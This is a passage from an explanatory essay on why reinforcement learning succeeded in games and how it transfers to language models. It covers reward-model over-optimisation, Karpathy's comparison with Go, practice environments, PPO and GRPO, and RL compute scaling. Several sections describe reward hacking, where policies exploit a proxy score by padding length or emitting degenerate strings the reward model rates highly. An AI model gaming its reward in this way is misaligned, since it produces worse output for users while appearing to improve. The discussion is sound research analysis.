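
The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly over-optimisation then lowers it. The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-n and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for RL, and then falls. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the proxy would think training was still going well. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then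 correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

They attribute most of the decline to the proxy learning patterns that hold only for ordinary replies. For example, if longer answers tend to be better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps.

Larger proxies and more data raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely learned anything. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve quality at a given distance from the starting model, although the researchers caution that this result may depend on their settings. They also calculated that collecting fresh comparisons as the policy changes should delay the decline. That would require raters throughout training, whereas a Go program can score any number of new games without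 human help.

An earlier experiment had found the same pattern with human judges instead of a gold model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). A little optimisation against the reward model produced summaries that people liked more. With further optimisation people liked them less, and eventually higher scores from the reward model went with worse summaries.

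Some later methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' RL formula describes these methods too, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse. Over-optimisation can therefore happen without a separate reward model.

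Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}.$$

Beyond a certain distance, further optimisation is useless without more comparisons, and adding comparisons helps only slowly. If the improvement were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, doubling the improvement achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

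They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak quality. Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the square root. The experiments again used a model in place of people, and reweighted or selected existing replies instead of training a policy with RL.

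### Karpathy's comparison with Go

The best-known statement of this view is *RLHF is just barely RL*, an August 2024 post by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Karpathy imagines that AlphaGo's developers had trained it with RLHF. They would have shown people pairs of board positions and asked which one they preferred. After collecting perhaps 100,000 comparisons, the developers would have trained a reward model to imitate this "vibe check" and then trained AlphaGo to reach positions that the reward model scored highly.

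Karpathy argues that this would have failed because people's impressions of a position are a poor guide to who will win, and because the program would soon have found bizarre positions that the reward model happened to rate highly. He says the same thing happens with language models, which may start answering prompts with strings such as "The the the the" because the reward model rates them highly. Developers can add these cases to the training data, but the policy then finds others, so they have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

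His first reason applies less well to the email than to Go. An email's friendliness depends largely on how people react to it, whereas a Go position is winning or losing regardless of what anyone thinks. Raters' impressions of the email are therefore much closer to the real goal, even though the raters aren't Sam. The second reason does apply to the email, and Gao and colleagues measured this effect.

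AlphaGo's value model was a neural network that estimated how good a position was, much as a reward model estimates how good an email is. But it had learned from finished games, and playing on from a position could expose a wrong estimate. A reward model for emails can be corrected only with more opinions about emails.

Karpathy wrote that nobody had yet convincingly shown "actual" RL on a language model in an open domain at scale. Verifiers have since made this kind of training routine for mathematics and much of coding. He listed telling a joke and rewriting Java code in Python among the tasks without an objective reward. Tests can now provide most of the reward for the Python program, but not for the joke.

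### What learned scores have achieved

Karpathy also accepted that RLHF is useful. He argued that people can often recognise a good answer they couldn't have written, such as a poem about paperclips. A model can therefore learn more from their choices than from their own writing, and the experiments support this.

Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the improvement came from longer summaries, which the reward model favoured more than people did. But after the researchers corrected for length, people still preferred the summaries from their 6.7-billion-parameter model to the posters' about 65% of the time.

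The study also compared its reward model, a network trained on people's opinions, with ROUGE, a fixed, easily computed score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human one. Selecting summaries by ROUGE stopped improving them sooner, and at a much lower quality, than selecting them by the reward model.

InstructGPT extended these results to a much wider range of requests, more than half of them for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Contractors preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built on, 85% of the time. Some of that improvement came from training the model to imitate contractors' answers before RL began, but contractors still preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time to a model that had received only this imitation training. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, so the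 model had not simply learned the tastes of a few people.

RL can substantially improve open-ended writing with a learned score, which the strictest version of this view would rule out. The evidence better fits a weaker version, that without a reliable score RL can improve writing only up to a point. AlphaZero could keep training as long as it found ways to win more games, because winning was always the goal. But a model trained against a fixed reward model eventually gets worse at what people wanted.

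More raters and better reward models would move that point further away, but the scores would still be based on the text alone. The contractors in Ouyang and colleagues' study saw each prompt and its replies, but not the situation in which someone would use them. A rater can say that the warm email sounds friendlier than the brief one, but someone has to send it to Sam to find out whether it gets the new figures by Thursday.

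## The view that the missing practice world is the obstacle

Some researchers think the main difference between games and open-ended tasks is that a game gives an agent a world in which it can fail millions of times, faster than real life and without hurting anyone. A Go program can go back to any position and play on from it as often as its developers can pay for. Most dealings with people happen only once. If the user sends Sam the warm email and Sam misses the deadline, nobody can return Sam to Monday morning and try the brief version.

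### How much practice the game systems had

Silver, Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go against itself in 34 hours, or about 170 games a second. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained AlphaStar for 44 days, running 16,000 StarCraft II matches at once for every agent in training.

The largest of these efforts was for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues described it in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their system, OpenAI Five, trained for ten months on about two million frames of play every two seconds, and then beat the world champions. OpenAI put the total at about 45,000 years of play.

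Nobody can practise negotiation by replaying it from the same starting point, as they can with a game. A negotiator who opens too low can't start again with a counterpart who has forgotten the offer. Lawsuits and friendships can't be replayed either, because even if everyone agreed to a second attempt, the first would have changed them.

### Resettable, efficient and rewardable

In November 2025 Karpathy listed three conditions that an environment must meet for an AI system to practise a task, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. It must be *resettable*, so that the agent can start a new attempt, and *efficient*, so that it can make a lot of them. It must also be *rewardable*, meaning that some automatic process can score each attempt. A task can meet some of these conditions and fail others:

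| Task | Resettable | Efficient | Rewardable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing Go | yes | yes | yes |
| Adding a feature to a copy of a program | yes | yes | largely, with tests |
| Rewriting the email, judged as text | yes | yes | only with a learned score |
| Buying something from a live website | no | no | yes |
| Winning a lawsuit | no | no | yes, after months or years |

A model can rewrite the email a thousand times from the same starting text, but no rule determines which version is best. A lawsuit usually ends in a clear result, but the lawyer gets only one attempt. Getting the figures from Sam by Thursday is more like the lawsuit, because the result is clear but there is only one chance to get it.

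In June 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a task has to be "grindable" as well as verifiable. His term covers the first two conditions, and means that many copies of an agent can attempt the task in parallel in a simulator that behaves predictably and can start over. Coding is grindable because developers can take a program with a missing feature and have a thousand agents write the feature, each in an identical copy of the program.

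Dwarkesh's main example of a task that is verifiable but not grindable is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary websites and applications as a person would. Checking whether the right item was ordered is easy, yet he observed that progress had been much slower than in coding and mathematics. A thousand agents can't all practise the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitations of Gmail or Slack, but this takes a lot of work. He accepts that other causes contribute, such as a shortage of good visual material in pretraining.

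The example has not held up well. The usual test of computer use is OSWorld, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024. People completed about 72% of its tasks, and the best model at the time completed 12%. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4% on a revised version in September 2025, and that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% in February 2026. Models had roughly reached the human figure some months before Dwarkesh wrote.

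But OSWorld runs every task on a virtual machine, a software copy of a computer that returns to its starting state after each attempt. The rapid progress was on a version of computer use that developers can have AI systems practice repeatedly, as his explanation would predict. He also expected computer use to improve quickly once AI systems could build the imitation websites themselves.

The lack of a practice world is harder to overcome in Dwarkesh's other examples: building a business, winning court cases, trading profitably for a day, and helping a candidate win an election. Each attempt takes place in the real world and may last months or years. Nobody can rerun it thousands of times with one decision changed to find out whether that decision mattered.

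### One result for thousands of steps

Reruns matter because of credit assignment. If a negotiation of 1,000 steps ends in a deal, the simplest policy gradient reinforces even the steps that nearly prevented it. A concession in the first week also changes which offers are possible in the fourth, so a sensible late move can fail because of an early mistake.

Telling a good step from a bad one can take tens of thousands of attempts. Suppose that naming a price first raises the chance of a deal from 50% to 51%, and that the agent does so in half of its $n$ attempts. The difference between the two success rates then has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. For the one-point effect to be twice as large as this error, we need

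$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}=0.01,\qquad n=40{,}000.$$

AlphaZero played 40,000 games in about four minutes. Holding 40,000 month-long negotiations one after another would take more than 3,300 years. Even detecting that a choice raised the chance of a deal by ten percentage points would take about 400 negotiations, or 33 years. A large company could hold many at once, but the people and issues would differ, and conditions would change in the meantime. In a simulator, a developer can restore the same position and vary a single move.

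RL has succeeded on tasks with long episodes. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20,000 steps, far more than most conversations. Berner and colleagues made credit assignment easier by adding smaller rewards during the game, for events such as collecting resources or killing an opponent. They could choose these rewards because they knew roughly what winning requires, and they had enough games to test whether the rewards helped. It is much less clear what to reward halfway through a negotiation, where a friendly tone might mean that a deal is close or that the other side is stalling.

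### How much information a result carries

We can also ask how much an agent could possibly learn from one result. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information, where one bit is what we learn from the toss of a fair coin. A task that the agent passes half the time gives the maximum of 1 bit. For a success rate of 1%, the formula gives

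$$H(0.01)\approx 0.01\times 6.64+0.99\times 0.0145\approx 0.08.$$

A success would give the agent 6.64 bits of information, but only one attempt in a hundred succeeds. The other 99 provide little information because we already expected them to fail. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the reward carries on average about 8 millionths of a bit per token.

The philosopher Toby Ord compared how much information models get from RL and pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. In pretraining, each token provides at most 16 bits, and about 3 once the model predicts text well. In RL on a reasoning problem, the model may write 10,000 tokens to receive a single bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. Tasks that take a person an hour or two may require a million tokens. For these, Ord estimated that RL provides roughly a millionth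 as much information as pretraining for the same amount of computation.

Ord gave several reasons to treat this number with caution. It is an upper limit on how much a model could learn, and the model may learn less. Partial credit could raise the limit. One bit about whether the model succeeded may also be worth more than many bits about the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

Dwarkesh, who had made a similar argument, later suggested that the low figure may even be an advantage. RL changes a model only as much as the outcome requires, so it overwrites less of what the model already knows.

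DeepSeek's results are a stronger reason for caution. At one bit each, the verdicts on all of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would fit into 700 kilobytes. Yet training raised its score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. A little information can evidently improve a model a lot if it is used to select among things the model can already sometimes do. Ord himself guessed that the gains are narrow, with RL able to greatly improve a model on the tasks it trains on but bringing fewer unplanned abilities than pretraining did. DeepMind's early Atari agents were narrow in this way, since training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another.

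Games have the same problem, since a game of Go also yields at most one bit of information, after about 150 moves. AlphaZero could still learn for three reasons. The most obvious is that each game took little compute to play. Self-play also meant that its opponent was always about as strong as it was, which kept its chance of winning near 50%, where a result carries the most information. Finally, its search gave the policy a target to imitate at every move, so the policy learned from more than the final result.

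A language model on long tasks has none of these advantages by default. If each of its episodes took a million tokens, it would have to write 21 trillion tokens to match AlphaZero's 21 million episodes, about twice Ord's rough figure for the text in GPT-4's pretraining. This assumes the task can run inside a data centre, and more computing power doesn't help if an attempt takes a month of somebody's time.

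### The Era of Experience

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of RL. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) agree that the game-playing systems never moved from simulation to reality, where problems are open-ended and have many ill-defined rewards instead of a single precise one. Training on human text offered a way around this, but in their view an agent that learns only from people can't go beyond what people know. They want agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions in the world.

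The most important change would be to the reward. RLHF relies on what Silver and Sutton call human *prejudgement*, in which a rater decides whether an action is good without seeing its consequences. They would replace this with *grounded* rewards, which measure the consequences. A health assistant's reward could combine its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's could be exam results. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by saying whether a cake was tasty after eating it, while an expert who has only read the recipe is guessing. A contractor who rates the email to Sam is prejudging it, and Sam's response is the grounded reward.

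Silver and Sutton also want agents to learn from long *streams* of experience. Today's chatbots mostly answer a request and carry little or nothing over to the next one. An agent that learned from a stream would keep adapting for months or years, and could take actions whose benefits come much later.

To decide which consequences count, they propose a second neural network that selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal, such as heart rate and step count for "improve my fitness". The user's reported satisfaction would then correct this network over time, so a small amount of human feedback could steer a large amount of learning. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee an agent with the right goals, and that people have fewer chances to step in when an agent acts alone for long periods.

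Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. But a proof checker meets all three of Karpathy's conditions, so AlphaProof's success is weak evidence that the same approach would work for health advice or emails.

Grounded rewards also make practice slower. A rater can judge a sleep plan in a minute, but its effect on sleep takes weeks to appear. Silver and Sutton make the same point about drug trials, and suggest that the delay may usefully slow AI self-improvement. But it also leaves an agent that needs tens of thousands of attempts with the original obstacle, the lack of a fast way to practice. As a partial solution, they propose a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of the agent's actions so that it can compare plans without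 carrying them all out.

### What Silver's company has shown

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to lead Ineffable Intelligence, a London company committed to RL. It raised $1.1 billion in April, and three of its senior recruits had worked with him on AlphaStar, as Kahn reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver said the company would put agents into simulations to learn to achieve goals and collaborate, but he gave few details about the simulations.

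In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, say it aims to build a system that discovers all its knowledge through its own experience, from motor skills upwards, without pretraining. NVIDIA, which is helping to build the computing infrastructure, says the system will learn from kinds of experience quite different from human language.

The company had published no paper, benchmark result or demonstration by 26 November 2026, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch (2026). Its plan is therefore not yet evidence for or against the view that experience is what language models lack. Even a success might provide little evidence about writing to Sam if the agents in the simulations never learn a human language.

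Sutton has instead founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. The Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* presents their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. If they are right, an agent's picture of the world will always be an approximation that needs updating, so practice in a simulation can prepare the agent for the world but can't replace learning in it.

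### Learning on the job

Language models already do a lot of real work, and Dwarkesh thinks AI companies are wasting their most valuable data. He estimates that 30% to 50% of a company's computing power goes into running models for users, and that almost none of this improves the models.

Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, does learn from its users by training on which edits they accept. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. At that rate, the 40,000 attempts needed to detect a one-point effect arrive in about nine seconds. This works because all the users supply the same kind of feedback on the same task. A model that works for one company on one project has to learn things that are true only there, and it has far fewer attempts to learn from.

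Within a single conversation, models can learn from very few examples because they can refer back to all the earlier text. The simplest way to extend this learning would be to let the text grow for months, but longer text needs more memory. Llama 3 70B, an open model that Dwarkesh uses as an example, needs about 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token, or 320 gigabytes for a million tokens. He argues that the model has to store the lessons in its parameters instead.

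*On-policy self-distillation* is one way of putting them there. Suppose that a model has spent a week working with a user and has noticed that Sam overlooks any deadline that isn't in the first line. The "teacher" is the model with the record $c$ of that week in front of it, and the "student" is the same model without the record. The student writes an email $y$ in response to a request $x$, and training reduces the gap between the two models' probabilities at every token:

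$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\big).$$

The student gradually learns to put the deadline first without seeing the record. This method needs no verifier, and it provides a signal at every token instead of only at the end. But if the student makes an early mistake, the rest of its answer follows from that mistake, and the teacher's probabilities there are of little use. Dwarkesh thinks developers can fix this by having the teacher rewrite the answer from the error onwards.

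More basically, the student can learn only what the teacher concluded. If the teacher drew the wrong lesson from a deadline Sam missed because of a dentist's appointment, the method will teach that lesson just as efficiently as a correct one. Dwarkesh imagines that by the end of 2027 a user might work with a model for a week and then give it a thumbs up or down, which would decide whether the model keeps what it learned. That verdict would provide at most one bit of information a week. The user may also give it before the consequences are known, which would make it a prejudgement in Silver and Sutton's sense.

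### Practising in a self-built simulation

Dwarkesh's most speculative proposal, which he calls "dreaming", is for a model to build its own practice world. After some real experience of a job, the model would write a simulation of it, try different strategies there and train on the ones that worked. The precedent is EfficientZero, a game-playing system that can probably beat a human novice at an Atari game after each has played it for two hours. For each step in the real game, EfficientZero plays out dozens of possible continuations in its learned model of the game.

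A model of an Atari game needs to predict only a screen and a score, and every real frame shows whether the prediction was right. Dwarkesh concedes that simulating the wider world is much harder. RL on a simulated Sam would also favour emails that worked only because the simulation was wrong, the kind of over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models. Correcting the simulation would require observing the real Sam's responses, each of which can take days.

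## The view that the same methods suffice once a model knows language

Some researchers doubt that language ever posed a special problem for reinforcement learning. They think that the methods that worked for games were good enough, but that agents lacked the general knowledge to make sensible attempts. Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, made this case in a 2025 blog post, *The Second Half*.

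### Algorithm, environment and prior

Yao divides RL into an algorithm, an environment and a prior. For decades researchers worked mostly on the algorithm. He points out that Sutton and Barto's standard textbook covers algorithms and almost never discusses the other two. Nearly every experiment started with a network that had no prior knowledge.

OpenAI's early plan was to work on environments. The company released Gym, a standard set of games for RL, and then tried to turn the internet and the computer into games through its Universe and World of Bits projects. An agent that could win those games would be able to do anything people do on a computer. Agents trained with RL later mastered Dota 2 and controlled a robotic hand, but they never came close to navigating the web, and an agent trained in one domain was no use in another.

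In Yao's account, GPT-2 and GPT-3 provided what had been missing. Pretraining gave these models common sense and a command of language, and developers could then train them into web agents and chatbots. He concludes that this prior knowledge may be the most important part of RL, although developers can obtain it without RL.

Knowing language was not enough. In 2019 Yao built CALM, an agent that used GPT-2 to play text adventures. It still needed millions of RL steps to improve at a single game, and what it learned didn't transfer to the next one. People do far better at a game they have never seen, and Yao attributes this to thinking. CALM could only pick a command, while a player can work out that the dungeon is dangerous, that they need a weapon and that there may be one in the locked chest.

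Yao argues that thinking helps an agent pretrained on language, although classical RL suggests it should hurt. Suppose one of two boxes holds a million dollars. A random choice is worth half a million on average. Adding $n$ empty boxes lowers the average to a million divided by $n+2$, which soon approaches zero. Thoughts are like empty boxes, because there are infinitely many of them and none earns a reward by itself. But a pretrained model, Yao says, has seen such thoughts in all kinds of text, and some of them help it find the money. If a little thought raises its chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 90%, the choice is worth 900,000 dollars on average, however many useless thoughts were available.

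Yao admits this is an intuition and that he can't fully explain why it works. R1-Zero provides firmer evidence. Its developers rewarded only the final answer and its format, and the model learned to write longer reasoning, check its work and try other approaches. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes much of this to pretraining, which included a lot of mathematics and code, so the model could already produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. Some web pages in its training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and R1-Zero may have picked up some of its habits from them.

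### From Dota 2 to InstructGPT

The history of one algorithm, PPO, supports the claim that the methods carried over from games to language. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and 49 Atari games. OpenAI then used it to train OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system, and about three years later to train InstructGPT.

| | OpenAI Five | InstructGPT |
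|---|---|---|
| Network before RL | 159 million parameters, no training | up to 175 billion parameters, pretrained and then trained on contractors' answers |
| Episode | a game of about 20,000 steps | one reply to one prompt |
| Choices at each step | 8,000 to 80,000 | about 50,000 tokens |
| Practice material | 80% of games against itself, 20% against older versions | 31,000 prompts from customers |
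| Reward | winning, plus smaller rewards during the game | the reward model's score, minus the KL penalty |
| Algorithm | PPO | PPO |

The number of choices at each step is about the same in both columns. The largest difference is in the first row.

One PPO update for a language model works as follows, with the warm version of the email to Sam as the example:

1. The model writes a reply to each prompt in a batch, and the program records the probability of every token it chose.
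2. The reward model scores each finished reply. Suppose the email gets 1.2.
3. The program subtracts the KL penalty, which it charges token by token. If the charges add up to 0.2, the email's total reward is 1.0.
4. A value model, another large network, has predicted the total reward from the text so far. This prediction is the baseline. If it was 0.7 at the start of the email, the *advantage* there is 1.0 − 0.7 = +0.3, which means that the email turned out better than expected.
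5. The algorithm raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, within limits.

The limits are PPO's main contribution. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and $A_t$ its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

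where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token that started at a probability of 0.10 and has a positive advantage earns nothing extra for rising above 0.12. If its advantage is negative, there is no further gain once it falls below 0.08.

Collecting attempts takes a lot of computation, so PPO takes several steps on each batch. Without the clip, those steps could move the policy a long way because of a few lucky attempts. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, setting the score of a random policy at 0 and the best result at 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the clip and −0.39 without it. The negative average was mainly due to one robot, which ended up performing much worse than it had at the start.

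None of this arithmetic depends on what the actions are. But RL made InstructGPT worse at some things the model could already do, such as translating French and answering questions about a passage. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the RL. A game-playing agent such as OpenAI Five wouldn't need this addition, because it starts training with no abilities to lose.

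### Replacing the value model with an average

PPO's value model takes a lot of memory and compute, since it is usually about as large as the language model. It is also hard to train, as DeepSeek found when it tried tree search, partly because a reasoning model may start again halfway through an answer to correct a mistake.

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without a value model and uses the average reward of a group of answers as the baseline. Suppose four answers to a mathematics problem receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages are

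$$\frac{1-0.5}{0.5}=+1,\qquad \frac{0-0.5}{0.5}=-1,\qquad -1,\qquad +1.$$

Every token in a correct answer gets an advantage of +1, and every token in a wrong one gets −1. If only one of the four answers had been correct, its tokens would have got +1.73 and the others −0.58, so the algorithm reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rare.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes GRPO as inspired by PPO, with a very similar objective. GRPO drops PPO's value model, but the advantage of doing so is mostly practical. When the DeepSeek researchers compared the two algorithms on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings but nearly caught up after they tuned one setting, which controls how much it relies on the value model.

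Developers changed the algorithm's settings more than the algorithm itself. In the first RL stage for R1, DeepSeek set $\epsilon$ to 10, which allows a ratio of up to 11 instead of 1.2. It also replaced the reference model for the KL penalty with the latest policy every 400 training steps, so that the model could gradually move far from where it began.

The method has become simpler over time. Lambert counts four networks in RLHF with PPO: the policy, the reward model, the frozen reference copy of the policy, and the value model. GRPO removes the value model, and a verifier can replace the reward model. Some recent work, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), also omits the KL penalty, so it doesn't need the reference copy and only the policy remains.

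### AlphaStar's actions and its human games

AlphaStar is the closest thing to a link between games and language models. No network could list all 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions, so AlphaStar chose the parts of each action one after another, with each choice depending on the ones before it. If $a^k$ is the $k$-th part of the action, then

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\prod_k \pi(a^k\mid s,\,a^{<k}).$$

A language model builds a reply out of tokens in the same way, and Vinyals and colleagues drew this comparison. Their network chose the location part of an action from a grid of 256 by 256 points, which gave it 65,536 options, about as many as there are tokens in a language model's vocabulary.

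The resemblance reflected the background of Oriol Vinyals, who led the project with David Silver and had worked on machine translation. He recalled in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Oriol Vinyals* episode that his experience with language had made him expect recorded human games to be very helpful. DeepMind (2019) predicted that AlphaStar's network design would in turn help with translation and language modelling.

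AlphaStar began with something much like pretraining. It learned to predict each action in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and then in 16,000 games won by very strong players. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked human players. RL raised this to 99.8%.

To find out how much the human games mattered, the researchers trained several versions in a simplified setting, with one map and one match-up. They rated the agents on a scale where a program that never acts scores 0, the game's "very easy" built-in opponent 418 and its "elite" opponent 603:

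| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None, RL only | 149 |
| Imitation only, no RL | 936 |
| RL starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| RL starting from imitation, with a KL penalty | 1,400 |
| RL starting from imitation, with a KL penalty and rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

Without human games, RL produced an agent that was weaker than the "very easy" opponent. This supports Yao's view, although more training might have helped. In the same table, RL from a good starting point scored only 84 rating points higher than imitation alone. RL was much more effective when the agent also had to stay close to human play during training.

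Vinyals and colleagues explain why with an example. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will lose more often when it first tries to use aircraft, so RL trains it to avoid them. Aircraft would help it win only after a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps, which it is very unlikely to carry out by chance. The KL penalty keeps the agent trying things that people do, even when it isn't yet good at them.

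The blog post *AlphaStar* (2019) observed that, even after imitation and practice, the program had a few solid plans and superb control of its units but hardly reacted to what its opponent was doing. In one game it had walled in its own units with factories. It could have lifted a factory out of the way, but it destroyed one instead and began to rebuild it before the units could leave. The post attributed these failures to the lack of any reasoning of the form "if I did X, they could do Y", and doubted that known RL designs could ever produce it. Yao thinks language supplies this ability.

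### Games that needed no human examples

Go is the obvious counterexample to the claim that the prior matters most. The original AlphaGo learned from millions of moves by human experts. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) showed that these examples were unnecessary. Its program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves, played five million games against itself and won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a champion.

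OpenAI Five didn't imitate human games either, and Dota 2 is at least as complicated as StarCraft. But its developers contributed their own knowledge in other ways. Berner and colleagues found that the smaller rewards they chose for events during the game were important for success. They also wrote fixed rules for some decisions, such as the order in which to buy equipment.

A strong prior is one of several ways to make sure that an untrained agent's attempts sometimes earn a reward. In Go the rules guarantee this, and in Dota 2 the developers achieved it by adding extra rewards. Neither approach works for the email to Sam, because random tokens would never produce an email worth rating and nobody knows how to reward partial progress toward a tactful sentence. Yao's claim is therefore well supported for open-ended writing.

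Prior knowledge of language also makes skills easier to reuse. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of Dota 2's 117 characters. When the publisher updated the game or the developers changed what the agent could see or do, the developers often had to alter the network to fit the new version without losing its skill. They performed this "surgery" more than twenty times in ten months. By contrast, a language model can receive a description of a new task in words.

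### More computing power and a million environments

Although the algorithm has changed little, companies now use it on a vastly larger scale. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture from December 2026, compared how many hours of GPU time three models spent on pretraining and on RL:

| Model | Pretraining | RL | RL relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
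| Beam, from Reflection AI (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | more than 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines (November 2026) | about 0.11 million | about 0.44 million | about 4 times |

Lambert had to estimate the pretraining figure for Inkling 2 Small. GPU-hours also overstate RL's share of the computation, because chips do less work per hour while a model generates text. Still, the change since R1 is large. Beam made more than 100 million attempts during RL, about twenty times as many as R1-Zero. Lambert also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining fell from 67% to 7% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing power between early 2024 and late 2026, while RL and other later training rose from 5% to 55%.

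Yao's claim that the prior matters most can be true even when companies use more computing power for RL than for pretraining, because RL only makes good use of that much computing power if the model starts out good enough to learn from it. The amount used for RL is better evidence that pretraining alone leaves a lot of ability undeveloped than evidence against Yao.

The number of environments has also grown. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five each trained on one game, while Lambert says the leading models now train on about a million environments, many of which require the model to act over many steps. Some developers also train separate specialist models and then merge them. Yao wrote that, with the right prior and environment, the algorithm might be the most trivial part of RL. That may be true, but developers still have to build the environments.

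### Keeping the chips busy

Lambert describes RL for the most advanced models as mostly a problem of engineering, stability and throughput. The simplest system would have the model answer a batch of questions, then update its parameters once all the answers were finished. But one answer may be a hundred times as long as another, so most of the chips would stand idle until the longest answer was done.

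Developers therefore use some chips to generate answers continuously while others train the model. In this *asynchronous* arrangement, the answers come from a slightly out-of-date version of the model. If the generating chips receive new parameters partway through an answer, its beginning and end can come from different versions.

There is a standard correction, called *importance sampling*, which multiplies each attempt's contribution by how much more likely the current policy would be to make it. Over a long answer, however, the correction can get out of hand. Suppose that the current policy gives every token a probability just 0.1% higher than the old one did. Over 10,000 tokens, the correction factor is

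$$1.001^{10{,}000}\approx 22{,}000,$$

and one answer would overwhelm the rest of the batch. Developers now cap the factor. The rounding mismatch between the generating and training programs causes the same trouble. In models that use only some of their parts for each token, the two programs may even choose different parts, so some developers record the generating program's choices and make the training program repeat them.

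Most of these problems are older than chatbots, though language models made the engineering harder. AlphaStar's developers ran its games separately from its training, so the games used parameters up to ten seconds old. They capped the correction factor, noting that the old and new policies were very unlikely to agree over many steps when there were so many possible actions. OpenAI Five's game machines sent in data about once a minute, without waiting for a game to end.

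### What the recipe can do

By early 2025, RL on a pretrained model was producing excellent results in competitions. DeepSeek-R1 did better than 96% of human participants on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. It did less well at everyday software engineering, solving 49% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real programs. The DeepSeek researchers had done little RL on such tasks because checking each attempt took too long, and they suggested running the checks asynchronously. They had also left mathematical proofs out of the training because it was hard to tell whether a proof was correct.

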